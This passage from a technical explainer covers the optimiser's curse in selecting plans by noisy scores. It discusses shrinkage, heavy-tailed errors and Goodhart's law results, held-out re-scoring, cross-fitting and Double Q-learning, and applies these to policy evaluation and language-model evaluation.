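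The result is even worse if the analyst estimates s from the scores. The scores have a variance of 5. Subtracting the assumed noise variance of 1 leaves 4, so the analyst attributes most of the noise to real differences between plans.

| What the analyst assumes | Shrinkage factor | Corrected score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise SD 2, s = 1 (correct) | 0.2 | 1.12 | 0 |
| Noise SD 1, s = 1 | 0.5 | 2.80 | 1.7 |
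| Noise SD 1, s estimated from the scores | 0.8 | 4.49 | 3.4 |

The analyst who fixed s at 1 could notice that something is wrong, because the scores should then have a variance of 2 instead of 5. The analyst who estimated s gets no such warning, because the fitted model matches the spread of the scores exactly. Only the sum s² + e² can be estimated from one set of scores, and separating s² from e² requires outside information.

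Scoring every plan twice is not enough, because it captures only the sampling noise. If half of the error variance in the running example is systematic, the analyst will estimate e² as 0.5 and s² as 1.5, and will shrink the winner's score only to 2.66. The plan would average that score if the same evaluator kept rescoring it, but it is worth 1.77.

### Hybrid shrinkage

The Meta experiments from the previous section showed that a single normal prior can shrink the largest effects too much. Mudd and colleagues respond with *hybrid shrinkage*, which gives each experiment its own prior variance. The method starts from a common prior with mean 0 and variance s², estimated from past experiments. For an experiment that scored V, it replaces that variance with (V² + s²)/4, so an extreme score widens its own prior and is shrunk less. As V grows, the gap between the raw and corrected scores approaches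 zero.

The formula also implies that the correction never exceeds one noise SD, much like the cap in the baseball example. This limit avoids shrinking an exceptional plan's score too far, but it leaves part of the optimiser's curse in place. In the running example, the formula would shrink a winning plan's score of 3.55 only to 2.74, although such a plan is worth 1.77 on average.

Mudd and colleagues found this trade-off in simulations. They generated true effects, added noise and kept the experiments with statistically significant gains. When the common normal prior was correct, ordinary shrinkage had no bias and the smallest errors. Hybrid shrinkage got worse as the noise increased, but much more slowly than the raw estimates did. They then moved the true mean away from zero while both methods still assumed it was zero. Ordinary shrinkage remained better for small shifts, but for larger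 ones it pulled the estimates down too far and the hybrid did better.

In another simulation the true effects had heavy tails, with a few far larger than a normal distribution would produce. Ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction when the tails were heaviest, while the hybrid beat the raw estimates on bias, squared error and interval coverage throughout. When selection also depended on a second, correlated metric that the analysis ignored, the hybrid had less bias than ordinary shrinkage at high correlations, but a larger squared error and unnecessarily wide intervals. On the 167 repeated experiments at Meta, the hybrid's estimates were about 21% closer to the repeat results than the raw estimates were, compared with 12% for ordinary shrinkage.

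These results assume that the prior is wrong but the noise level is right. If the noise SD is 2 but the analyst enters 1, the hybrid lowers a score of 5.61 only to 4.99.

### When an extreme score is evidence of error

Hybrid shrinkage treats extreme scores as credible because some plans may be extremely good. But if errors are sometimes extreme, a very high score can be a reason to trust the evaluator less. Denrell and Liu (2012) make this point about people and firms in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. Luck, and processes in which early success breeds more success, can produce outstanding results that are weak evidence of ability. The top performers may then have lower expected ability than those just below them.

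The key factor is how quickly large errors become rare. To reach a given score, a plan worth 1 needs a slightly smaller error than a plan worth 0. The table gives the ratio of the two plans' probabilities of reaching that score under three error distributions: a normal distribution with SD 1, an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a power law with density proportional to x^−3.5.

| Error distribution | Score of 4 | Score of 8 | Score of 16 |
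|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 33 | 1,808 | 5.4 million |
| Exponential | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.25 |

With normal errors, the higher the score, the more strongly it favours the better plan. With exponential errors, a score of 16 is no better evidence than a score of 4. With power-law errors, an error of 16 is hardly rarer than one of 15, so the evidence gets weaker at high scores and the posterior moves back toward the prior.

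El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results that match these patterns. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They study how the average true value of options scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. With normal true values and errors, the average keeps rising. If the true values lie between 0 and 1, the average levels off with exponential errors, while with power-law errors it rises and then falls, until strict selection is no better than no selection. As a rough guide for thick-tailed errors, they calculate that a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the true value should not be used to select fewer than the top 49% of options, and that safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

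Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version. If the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, a plan's expected true value approaches the average of all plans as its score rises. The search then ends up doing no better or worse on average than a random choice. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and the true values have no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound.

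If the error depends on the true value, selection can do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but has a heavier tail for worse options. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value of what is selected eventually falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that dependence does not change the kind of result when true values and errors both have light tails. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, in *When More Selection is Worse*, describe a similar reversal over time, in which the average skill of survivors first rises and then declines.

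Even a small change to the running example can make this matter. Suppose 99% of scores have the usual error SD of 1, but the remaining 1% are faulty and have an error SD of 10. The total error variance is then 1.99. The last two columns of the table show the results of ordinary and hybrid shrinkage when the analyst knows this variance but not the mixture behind it.

| Score | Chance that the score is faulty | Expected true value | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
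|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 7% | 1.87 | 1.34 | 2.72 |
| 5 | 39% | 1.53 | 1.67 | 3.83 |
| 6 | 91% | 0.34 | 2.01 | 4.94 |
| 8 | 99.99% | 0.08 | 2.68 | 7.13 |

The decision maker should prefer a plan that scored 4 to one that scored 8. All plans have the same prior and the same error distribution, and in the normal model this meant that shrinkage could not alter the ranking. Here it does. In a search over 100 plans, the chance of at least one faulty score is 63%. (Far beyond the end of the table the expected value creeps upward again, because even the faulty scores have normal errors.)

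Analysts who assume normal errors will never find this pattern, because the posterior mean then rises with the score under every prior, at a rate equal to the posterior variance divided by the error variance, e². A few huge scores among many ordinary ones will look like a few excellent plans, but analysts cannot tell from the scores alone whether the heavy tail comes from the plans or from the errors.

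Kwa and colleagues had a language model write 16,000 short texts and scored them with a reward model, a model trained to predict human ratings. The scores looked approximately normal, which suggests that the reward model's errors on ordinary texts have light tails. This is weaker evidence about texts that a planner finds by searching for high scores. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors and true values are independent in practice.

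### Does Bayes beat Goodhart?

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a Bayesian defence against Goodhart's law. A decision maker would assign probabilities to many candidate objectives and maximise the expected value, instead of optimising one imperfect objective. Demski (2019) objected in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* and withdrew an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning eliminates even the predictable disappointment that selection causes.

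Demski first asks why a mixture of objectives should be safer than the individual objectives. A weighted average of somewhat wrong objectives is itself somewhat wrong. It may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but that is only a difference of degree.

Bayesian guarantees also usually require *realizability*, meaning that one of the hypotheses considered is true. This condition will often fail, because the world is more complicated than any distribution a decision maker can write down. Demski thinks we need *calibration* instead, meaning that the estimates can't be systematically improved by raising or lowering them according to their size. If options with an estimate above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner will learn to lower such estimates. Bayesian updating does not ensure calibration when every hypothesis is wrong.

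Demski adds that even if the true objective is among the candidates, it may have little influence. If it has less than half the weight, the best plan for the mixture might sacrifice it completely to satisfy the others.

Armstrong's reply in the comments accepts that realizability is necessary but argues that it can be achieved. In Armstrong's research, a specified procedure constructs the desired objective from human preferences, so a large enough set contains the correct objective by definition. People also do not need to foresee every problem, provided that their preferences would lead them to recognise one when it arose. Armstrong argues that the threshold of one half applies only if the true objective is roughly proportional to resources. If losing any key ingredient is very harmful, the best compromise will retain some of each. Demski agrees that such information helps but doubts that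 it solves the problem completely, and prefers methods that do not need a true hypothesis in the set.

The dispute over weights is about what the decision maker should value. Shrinkage only adjusts the estimate of how well a plan meets the chosen values, so neither the one-half threshold nor Armstrong's answer to it affects the correction.

The correction depends on realizability, that is, on whether the analyst's hypotheses include the truth. Suppose the true noise SD is 2 and s = 1. An analyst who knows s but is unsure whether the noise SD is 1 or 2 can quickly infer that it is 2 from a hundred scores with a variance near 5, and will then make the right correction. If the analyst is instead sure that the noise SD is 1 and considers s = 1 and s = 2, the same scores will make the analyst almost certain that s is 2. The winner's corrected score will then be 4.49 for a plan worth 1.12. Armstrong's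 construction does not help here, because a procedure that defines the objective does not also determine how an evaluator errs.

The argument about mixtures also applies here. The *AISC team report*, written in 2023 by a group that examined Demski's argument, confirms that choosing by posterior means leads to no predictable disappointment if the beliefs are ideal. If the beliefs are only estimates, the posterior mean is another imperfect score, and maximising it favours plans for which the beliefs are too optimistic, as happened in the previous section when there were 100 million widgets. The group suspects that adding beliefs about the beliefs only moves the problem up a level.

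An analyst can directly apply the calibration part of Demski's proposal by following up past winners and comparing their corrected scores with their true values. For the analyst who mistook a noise SD of 2 for 1 and kept s at 1, ten winners would be enough to reveal the error. Their corrected scores would exceed their true values by 1.7 on average, with a standard error of about 0.3. The true values must come from a source other than the scores that selected the winners. The check also offers little protection for extreme values that have rarely come up before, a limitation Demski notes of calibrated learning in general.

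## What does re-scoring the winner with a held-out evaluator achieve?

Shrinkage needs a prior and a noise level, and a mistake about either leaves the winner's corrected score wrong. A decision maker who can obtain one more score of the right kind needs neither. The procedure has four steps:

1. The planner searches as usual, using the original evaluator's scores.
2. The decision maker freezes the winner. From here on, nobody alters the plan or swaps it for another.
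3. A held-out evaluator, which played no part in finding or choosing the plan, scores the winner once.
4. The decision maker reports that score instead of the one that won the search.

Some clinical trials follow the same steps. *Conditionally unbiased estimation in the normal setting with unknown variances* describes a common two-stage design in which researchers pick the best-performing treatment after an interim analysis and then test it on an independent sample of patients.

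### Why the new score is unbiased

Let H stand for everything that influenced the choice, including all the original scores, and let w be the winner. The new score is F = μ_w + ε, where ε is the held-out evaluator's error. The procedure requires that this error average zero given the choice:

E[ε | H, μ_w] = 0.

Given H, w is a fixed plan, so E[F | H, μ_w] = μ_w. Averaging over all the ways the search could have gone gives E[F] = E[μ_w]. This argument doesn't apply to the winner's first score, because that score's error is part of H and helped the plan win.

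The argument needs no prior, and it holds for any number of plans and any size or shape of error. It also doesn't matter how the planner found the winner, as long as no information about the held-out evaluator's errors reached the search.

In best-of-N selection, a judge scores N answers J times each, and the answer with the highest average wins. Shah and Li (2026) state in *Holdout Best-of-N* that one more score of the winner is enough for an unbiased estimate if its expected value, given which answer won, equals the judge's long-run average for that answer. This takes NJ + 1 scores in total, or 101 for a search over 100 plans scored once each. The same judge can supply the extra score, because Shah and Li are estimating that judge's own long-run average. Estimating a plan's true value is harder, because the condition fails if the new evaluator tends to overrate the same plans as the old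 one.

In the running example, the winner's original score averages 3.55, while a fresh score with an independent error averages 1.77, the winner's average true value. If the noise SD is 2 but the analyst thinks it is 1, the fresh score still averages the correct value, now 1.12, whereas shrinkage gave 2.80 or worse.

One fresh score is right on average but imprecise. Its error has an SD of 1, compared with 0.71 for shrinkage with the correct prior. Averaging k independent fresh scores reduces the error SD to 1/√k, so two scores match shrinkage, four give an SD of 0.5, and a hundred give 0.1. Scoring the winner a hundred times takes as much evaluation as the whole search.

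Re-scoring the winner of a search on held-out questions can show that an apparent improvement made performance worse. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) tested programs that improve a language model's instructions by trial and error. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, one program accepted one of 20 edits. That edit raised the score on the selection questions from 0.620 to 0.776 but lowered the score on held-out questions by 3.2 percentage points. On a set of mathematics problems, the same program gained 6 points on the selection set and 3.6 on held-out problems. The selection scores alone would not have shown that only the mathematics gain carried over to held-out problems.

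The bias also favours teams that try more candidates. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated two systems of identical quality that choose among different numbers of candidates. When each was scored on the data used to pick its best candidate, the system with more candidates scored higher 71% to 88% of the time. The inflation grew from 1.5 points with 3 candidates to 4.0 points with 50, while estimates from held-out items stayed within 0.4 points of the true score.

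### Why the original scores cannot do the same job

Could a clever formula remove the bias from the original scores without a prior? Shah and Li prove that none can if the selection used all of them, and the simplest case shows why. Suppose two plans each face one test item, which they pass with probabilities p and q. The planner keeps the plan that passes and tosses a coin if both pass or both fail. The winner's true pass rate is then, on average,

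(p + q)/2 + (p − q)²/2.

This expression contains p². An estimate based on the two results can take only four values, one for each combination of pass and fail, so its average always has the form a + bp + cq + dpq. No choice of a, b, c and d produces a p² term, so no estimate is unbiased for every p and q. Shah and Li extend the argument to larger pools and more scores per plan. A fresh test of the winner avoids the problem because its average is the winner's pass rate. (The alternative is to keep some of the original scores out of the selection, as cross-fitting does.)

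Masihuddin and Misra (2023), in *On Estimating the Selected Treatment Mean under a Two-Stage Adaptive Design*, note the same impossibility for normal scores. They also consider what to do with the winner's first score once a fresh one exists. Averaging the two brings back half of the bias. In the running example, the average is 2.66, which is 0.89 too high. *The benefits of covariate adjustment for adaptive multi-arm designs* calls using only the fresh score "unbiased but inefficient", because it ignores the information in the first score.

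There is a best unbiased compromise, which Cohen and Sackrowitz introduced in 1989. Let A be the average of the winner's two scores, R the runner-up's first score and e the known noise SD. The estimate is

A − (e/√2) × φ(z)/Φ(z), with z = √2 (A − R)/e.

The amount subtracted depends on how close the runner-up came to winning. Suppose the winner scored 3.55 at first and 1.77 on re-scoring, so the average, A, is 2.66. If the runner-up scored 3.0, the estimate is 1.86, close to the fresh score. If the runner-up scored only 1.0, the estimate is 2.64, almost the plain average, because the plan would have won even if its first score had been much less lucky. The formula requires the noise level but no prior, and Masihuddin and Misra derive a version that estimates the noise level from the data.

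They also prove that, with two treatments, the plain average's expected squared error is no larger than if there had been no selection, and that no other estimate has a smaller worst-case error. This doesn't carry over to wide searches. With 100 plans in the running example, the plain average has an expected squared error of 1.18, compared with 1 for the fresh score alone.

### What re-scoring leaves undone

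Re-scoring the winner corrects the estimate of its value but does not change which plan is chosen. In the running example, the winner is still worth 0.74 less, on average, than the truly best plan. A new score for the winner, however precise, does not show that a better plan exists or which one it is.

In *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), a search produced 60 versions of the software around a language model and estimated their quality from a fifth of the validation tasks. On the full set of 130 tasks, the version with the highest estimate ranked 12th with a score of 51.3%, while the best version scored 54.7%. Re-scoring only the estimated winner would have revealed its 51.3% score, but identifying the best version required re-testing all 60.

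Re-testing several candidates is often sensible, but it turns the held-out scores into selection scores. Suppose a search ends with ten finalists whose first scores are equal. Their true values still differ, with the posterior variance of 0.5 from the section on shrinkage. The decision maker scores each finalist once more, with a noise SD of 1, and keeps the highest. The formula for the optimiser's curse applies again, now with s² = 0.5, e² = 1 and an expected maximum of 1.54 for ten draws:

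- The new winner's true value is 0.5/√1.5 × 1.54 = 0.63 above the finalists' average.
- Its fresh score is too high by 1/√1.5 × 1.54 = 1.26.

The second round was worth running because it improved the choice, but the decision maker can't report its top score as an unbiased estimate. Getting an unbiased estimate requires freezing the new winner and scoring it again.

A pass mark has the same effect, and it is easier to overlook. If a firm repeats the 100-plan search many times and adopts a winner only when its single fresh score exceeds 2.5, about 28% of winners pass. Their fresh scores average about 3.3, nearly a full point above their average true value of about 2.3, even though fresh scores are unbiased across all frozen winners.

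### A survey of 55 papers

Researchers who use data to optimise decisions rarely evaluate the result this way. For *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimate a model, use it to optimise a decision and report the improvement. They found 55, on topics such as pricing and patient care. In 53 of them, the reported improvement was calculated from a model's predictions.

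| Practice among the 53 papers | Papers |
|---|---|
| Evaluated the optimised decisions with exactly the model that chose them | 35 |
| Held out data, but only to test the model's predictions | 11 |
| Held out data and trained a separate evaluation model on it | 4 |
| Used held-out data to adjust the model's predicted outcomes | 2 |

Even the four papers with a separate evaluation model used one of the same family as the model that chose the decisions.

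Researchers rely on models because past data show how patients fared on the treatments they received, but not how they would have fared on others. A new policy recommends many treatments that patients never received, so a model is used to estimate those outcomes. In 25 of the papers, the authors defended using a model by citing its predictive accuracy.

A model's average accuracy on past decisions doesn't guarantee accuracy for the option the optimiser chooses, because the optimiser moves away from those decisions. In the first section's treatment example, suppose the benefit rises steadily up to 99% of the range and then drops to zero. A straight line fitted to the data explains 96% of the variation in outcomes. But the model picks the top level, where the line predicts 99.5% of the best possible benefit and the actual benefit is zero.

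A richer model does not necessarily help. In the paper's second example, refugees can go to location A or B, and their job prospects depend on a personal characteristic x with the same slope b in both. Nearly all past refugees went to B. The model has one coefficient for x and another for x in location B, so it could represent the truth. But it is fitted with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, so the slope is split into two coefficients of b/2, which incur a smaller penalty than one of b. Predictions for B use both coefficients and are right. Predictions for A use only the first, which is half the true slope, so they are too optimistic for people with a negative x. The optimised policy sends these people to A, and the predicted average gain is about 0.20b when the true gain is zero. A second model trained on fresh data would split the slope in the same way and also predict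 a gain.

The researchers then built a larger simulation, based on a real proposal for assigning refugees to American cities. They generated employment outcomes so that no reassignment could change the overall employment rate once every location was full. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, optimised the placement of 1,000 others across 43 locations, and repeated this 250 times. Using the original proposal's modelling and evaluation method, they predicted an improvement in employment of around 60%. Published estimates for such schemes range from 22% to 75%. Two other types of model produced smaller false gains, although the researchers warn that this ranking changes with the simulation's settings.

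The simulation shows that the method can produce a large apparent gain where none exists, though the researchers point out that this does not prove the real schemes fail.

### Scoring a policy with real outcomes

A held-out evaluator for such a policy can use outcomes instead of predictions. *Inverse probability weighting* uses a test group whose members were randomly assigned treatments with known probabilities. It keeps only the people whose treatment matches the policy's recommendation and divides each person's outcome by the probability of that match. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of matching counts ten times when they match, so each person counts once on average. The estimate is unbiased if the test outcomes were not used to choose the policy.

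It is also noisy. If the 43 locations were equally large, only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees would match. In the simulation, the estimates centred on the correct answer of zero but varied too much to be useful.

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of check to real data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They re-evaluated their 2018 refugee assignments, for which the model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points over an employment rate of 33.7%. Inverse probability weighting estimated a gain of 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 28.8. A variant that corrects the model's predictions with actual outcomes gave 9.6 points, with an interval from −4.5 to 23.6. Across ten combinations of data, models and assignment rules, all 30 outcome-based estimates were positive, ranging from 1.6 to 20.7 points, and most were statistically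 significant.

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive their original results. They suggest that their models may have pulled predictions toward the average strongly enough to offset it, much as shrinkage does. The evidence favours a real gain, but its size is less certain because the 30 estimates reuse much of the same data and the intervals are wide enough to allow for a substantial overstatement.

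### Choosing a plan that the test can confirm

With such noisy tests, a good policy can easily fail to show a significant improvement. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) therefore change the search to look for policies with both a high expected gain and a high expected *z-score* in the held-out test. The z-score is the gain divided by its standard error. Usually no single policy maximises both, so their method computes the best trade-offs between them.

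With one treatment and a control, the solution is simple. Each person starts with the treatment probability from the original experiment. The method then shifts that probability in proportion to

estimated effect of treatment / variance of that person's contribution to the test,

until it reaches 0 or 1. A larger multiplier gives a more ambitious policy with a less certain test result. Suppose two patients benefit equally from a treatment, but the outcome has an SD of 1 for one of them and 0.1 for the other. In a simple version of the model, treating both gives an expected z-score of about 2. Changing mainly the second patient's treatment, and leaving the first close to random assignment, raises it to about 10.

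Bastani and colleagues tried the method on a trial in which about 680,000 pharmacy patients received one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or none. They trained models on 474,667 patients and kept 203,429 for the test. The model predicted that giving each patient its highest-rated message would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. The held-out estimate was 3.5% and not statistically significant. The new method produced a policy whose held-out estimate was also 3.5%, but significant at the 95% level. The policy reached significance by assigning about half of the patients at random among several messages, which kept it closer to the original trial and made better use of the test data. A more cautious policy reached the 99% level with half the estimated improvement.

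The model's estimates for the new policies were still far too optimistic, so the held-out test remained necessary. The test stays unbiased if the search uses the training data and the test patients' characteristics, but not their treatments or outcomes. The decision maker must also choose one compromise before seeing the test results, because trying several and keeping one that passes would introduce selection bias again. Bastani and colleagues warn about this, but in the vaccination study they evaluated the whole range of compromises on the test patients and seem to have picked the two policies based on those results, so the stated confidence levels are probably somewhat too high.

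## How does cross-fitting reuse the same scores without bias?

Re-scoring the winner takes at least one new evaluation, which is sometimes impossible to get. If the evaluator has already scored every plan several times, cross-fitting can produce an unbiased figure from the stored scores. The decision maker picks a winner using some of the scores, estimates its value using the rest, then swaps the roles of the two sets and averages the two estimates.

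### Three scores per plan

Suppose an evaluator has scored three plans three times each, with independent errors.

| Plan | First score | Second score | Third score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6.33 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6.00 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5.00 |

Plan A has the highest average, so a naive report would give 6.33. Shah and Li rotate the scores instead:

1. Choose with the first and second scores. Plan A leads with an average of 7.5, and its third score is 4.
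2. Choose with the second and third scores. Plan B leads with 6.5, and its first score is 5.
3. Choose with the third and first scores. Plan A leads with 6.5, and its second score is 6.

The cross-fitted estimate is the average of 4, 5 and 6, which is 5.

In each round, the winner is valued with a score that was not used to choose it. On average, that score therefore equals the winner's long-run score from this evaluator, just as a fresh score would. The rounds are not independent, because each score is used to choose the winner in two rounds and held out in the third. The average of the held-out scores is still unbiased, because averaging unbiased estimates adds no bias even when they depend on each other.

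Because the rounds chose A twice and B once, 5 estimates what the decision maker gets, on average, by scoring every plan twice and keeping the best one, rather than the value of plan A itself. Choosing with all three scores works slightly better. In the running example with 100 plans, the plan chosen on two scores is worth 2.05 on average, and the plan chosen on three is worth 2.17. The cross-fitted estimate averages 2.05, so it is 0.12 too low for a decision maker who adopts the plan with the best three-score average. That plan's own average score is 2.90, which is 0.72 too high. With ten scores per plan, the cross-fitted estimate is only about 0.01 too low.

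Rotation, like re-scoring by the same evaluator, removes only the bias caused by sampling noise. If half of the error variance in the running example is systematic, the cross-fitted estimate averages 2.84 for plans worth 1.90.

### Cross-validation, double machine learning and Double Q-learning

Cross-validation is the oldest method related to cross-fitting. It tests a model on data the model was not trained on, and rotates the data so that each part is used for testing. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, cites a version from 1931 and notes that the statistician Mervyn Stone described a nested form, called "double cross", in 1974.

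The term "cross-fitting" comes from *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016). Analysts first fit a model of background factors and then use it to estimate a treatment's effect. If they use the same data for both steps, the model's overfitting biases the estimate. *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022) calls this "double-dipping" and traces sample splitting back nearly half a century. In the 2016 paper's simulation, using a separate half of the sample for each step removed the bias, and swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates made the result about as precise as one from the full sample. According to *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025), swapping recovers the precision lost by splitting because every observation contributes to both steps.

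Each round of cross-fitting chooses with fewer scores, so it tends to choose a slightly worse plan. This is why the estimate above averages 2.05 instead of 2.17.

The application closest to planning is in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions work best. The standard algorithm, Q-learning, updates its estimate for an action partly from the highest estimated value among the possible next actions, so the optimiser's curse affects every update. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) explains that the program builds its estimates on other imperfect estimates, and that the overestimation can persist throughout training.

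Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), replaced the single maximum with a *double estimator*. The program keeps two sets of estimates, using one to pick the best next action and the other to estimate its value. This removes the overestimation, but the resulting estimate can be too low.

The double estimator's estimate can be too low because Q-learning requires the value of the best action, while the estimator is unbiased for the action it picks, which is sometimes worse. Van Hasselt proved in 2013 that cross-validation with unbiased scores never overestimates the best option's value on average, and underestimates it whenever there is some chance of picking a worse option. If all the options are equally good, the bias is zero, although this is the worst case for the naive maximum.

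The underestimate can be larger than the naive overestimate. In the running example, the best of the 100 plans is worth 2.51 on average. With three scores per plan, the highest average score is 0.39 above this figure and the cross-fitted estimate is 0.46 below it. Van Hasselt cites proofs that the value of the best option has no unbiased estimator, even for two options with normal errors. Van Hasselt sees one advantage in an estimate that is never too high on average. If it exceeds a baseline, the decision maker has better reason to think that some option beats the baseline.

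Van Hasselt also considers the reverse split, choosing a plan with one part of the scores and valuing it with all the others. With three scores per plan in the running example, this estimate averages only 1.77, because the choice is based on just one score per plan. But the estimate is less noisy, because each choice is valued with two scores.

### Which selection rules can stored scores evaluate?

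Shah and Li work out what is possible in general when an evaluator has scored every plan K times. They want to estimate the value of a selection rule that scores each plan J times and keeps the plan with the highest average. This value is the long-run score of the chosen plan, averaged over all the ways the rule's J scores per plan could turn out. They assume that all scores are independent and that each plan's score distribution stays the same, but the distributions can have any shape and can differ between plans.

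Under these conditions, an unbiased estimate exists if and only if J is smaller than K. When J is smaller, the decision maker can choose an option using J scores, estimate its value from the remaining K − J, and then rotate which scores are used for each step. Shah and Li call the version with J = K − 1 "Holdout".

To prove that J cannot reach K, they extend the p² argument from the previous section. Suppose two plans face pass-or-fail tests, the first passes each test with probability p and the second never passes. The rule gives each plan J tests. It picks the first plan unless that plan fails all J tests, in which case it tosses a coin. The rule's value is therefore

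p × [1 − ½ (1 − p)ᴶ].

Multiplied out, this is a polynomial whose highest power is p to the J + 1.

An estimate from K stored tests assigns a number to each possible pattern of passes and failures. A pattern in which the first plan passes c of its K tests has probability pᶜ(1 − p)ᴷ⁻ᶜ, which contains no power of p above K. The estimate's average is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so it contains no higher power either. The two polynomials can agree for every p only if J + 1 is at most K.

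The limit makes intuitive sense, because the rule needs J tests to choose a plan and one more to value it. Adding more plans doesn't help, because if the extra plans always score lower than these two, the highest power remains in the formula. For two plans, Shah and Li prove the same limit when the errors are normal and the analyst knows their SD, so knowing the noise level would not be enough to avoid the limit.

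One fresh score of the winner, the remedy from the previous section, supplies the missing test and so lifts the limit.

A rule that uses more scores usually chooses better, but Shah and Li give an exception. One plan is worth 0 and the other 0.5, and every error is +1 or −1 with equal probability. With one score each, the better plan loses only if its error is −1 and the other plan's is +1, which happens a quarter of the time, so the rule is worth 0.375 on average. With two scores each, the better plan loses 5 times in 16, and the rule is worth 0.344. An estimate for the rule with K − 1 scores can therefore be too high for the rule with all K.

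### The price of unbiasedness

Removing the bias makes the estimate noisier. Shah and Li measure this by the worst-case expected squared error, for normal errors with a common SD and a fixed number of plans. With J = K − 1, this error shrinks like 1/√K for the best unbiased estimate and like 1/K for the best estimate when bias is allowed. Halving it therefore takes about four times as many scores if the estimate must be unbiased, and twice as many if it can be biased.

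Near ties cause the slow rate. Suppose two plans are equally good and each has two scores. If plan A scores higher both times, cross-fitting picks A in both rounds and averages its two scores, so the estimate is usually too high. If A scores higher the first time and B the second, cross-fitting values A by its second score and B by its first, each the lower score in its round, so the estimate is usually too low. The errors of the two rounds tend to go in the same direction, so averaging the rounds cancels less noise than averaging independent scores would.

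For two equally good plans and an error SD of 1, Shah and Li's formulas give the following expected squared errors.

| Scores per plan | Winner's own average | Cross-fitted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.357 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.118 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| 400 | 0.003 | 0.014 |

They also simulated larger pools. The next table shows the squared errors for eight plans with 16 scores each. The rule applies to either all eight plans or a random four of them. With four, both estimates average over all 70 possible groups.

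| True values | All eight: winner's average | All eight: cross-fitted | Random four: winner's average | Random four: cross-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.080 | 0.045 |
| Two tied for best, the rest lower | 0.063 | 0.118 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| Each plan 1 below the one before | 0.062 | 0.067 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

The biased estimate has the smaller error in five of the six comparisons. The full study also included pools of four plans and tests with 4 and 64 scores per plan. In that study, the biased estimate was better in all nine cases with two plans tied for best.

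These figures describe the error for a single pool of plans. People who evaluate a language model usually average over many prompts, each with its own pool of answers, which reduces noise but not bias. When all eight plans are equal and the rule considers all of them, the winner's average score is about 0.36 too high. This bias contributes 0.127 of the squared error of 0.150. Over 100 such prompts, the squared error would still be about 0.127 for the naive average, but about 0.002 for the cross-fitted average. Cross-fitting would already be more accurate with two prompts.

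The added error also falls if J stays well below K. When a rule chooses between two equally good plans using only half of the available scores, the best unbiased estimate has a squared error of about 0.85/K, slightly less than the 1/K of the chosen plan's average. Calculating that estimate requires knowing the noise level.

If the scores have not been collected yet, cross-fitting may not be the most efficient way to use a fixed number of them. Shah and Li simulated a rule that scores eight plans once each and picks the highest. They estimated its value in three ways, with four scores available per plan. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.24 for cross-fitting, 0.38 for a simple split that chooses with the first score and values the winner with its other three, and 0.85 for reporting the winning score. Cross-fitting was the most accurate for a given pool of plans, but it needs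 all 32 scores, while the simple split needs only 11. If the same total number of scores is spread over many pools, the simple split's variance is about 18% lower than cross-fitting's with four scores per plan, and 21% lower with eight. These figures leave out the work of generating the plans, which would favour cross-fitting because it uses fewer pools.

Other simulations supported the theorem. When the simulated judge's scores were independent, the average cross-fitted estimate matched the known value to within sampling error in all nine configurations tested. In the four with normal errors, reusing the selection scores overstated the value by 0.02 to 0.43. The bias returned when each plan's scores shared part of their error. Because all the scores were synthetic, these experiments do not show whether a real judge's repeated scores are independent enough.

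### SIREN and the MMLU-Pro experiments

Cross-fitting can split test items instead of repeated scores. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* uses this idea in SIREN, a method for reporting results after a program has searched for better instructions for a language model. It works as follows:

1. The search program looks for good instructions with its own set of items and ends with a shortlist. In the random-search experiments this held ten candidates. The researchers then freeze the shortlist.
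2. They take a separate pool of test items and split it at random into two halves.
3. They measure each candidate's accuracy s on the first half and give the candidate a weight proportional to exp(s/τ). The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour the leader.
4. They measure every candidate's accuracy on the second half and take the weighted average.
5. They repeat the split ten times and average the results.
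6. For the margin of error, they calculate how much each item affected the final figure, both through the second-half accuracies and through the weights. They then reweight the items at random 2,000 times and see how much the figure varies.

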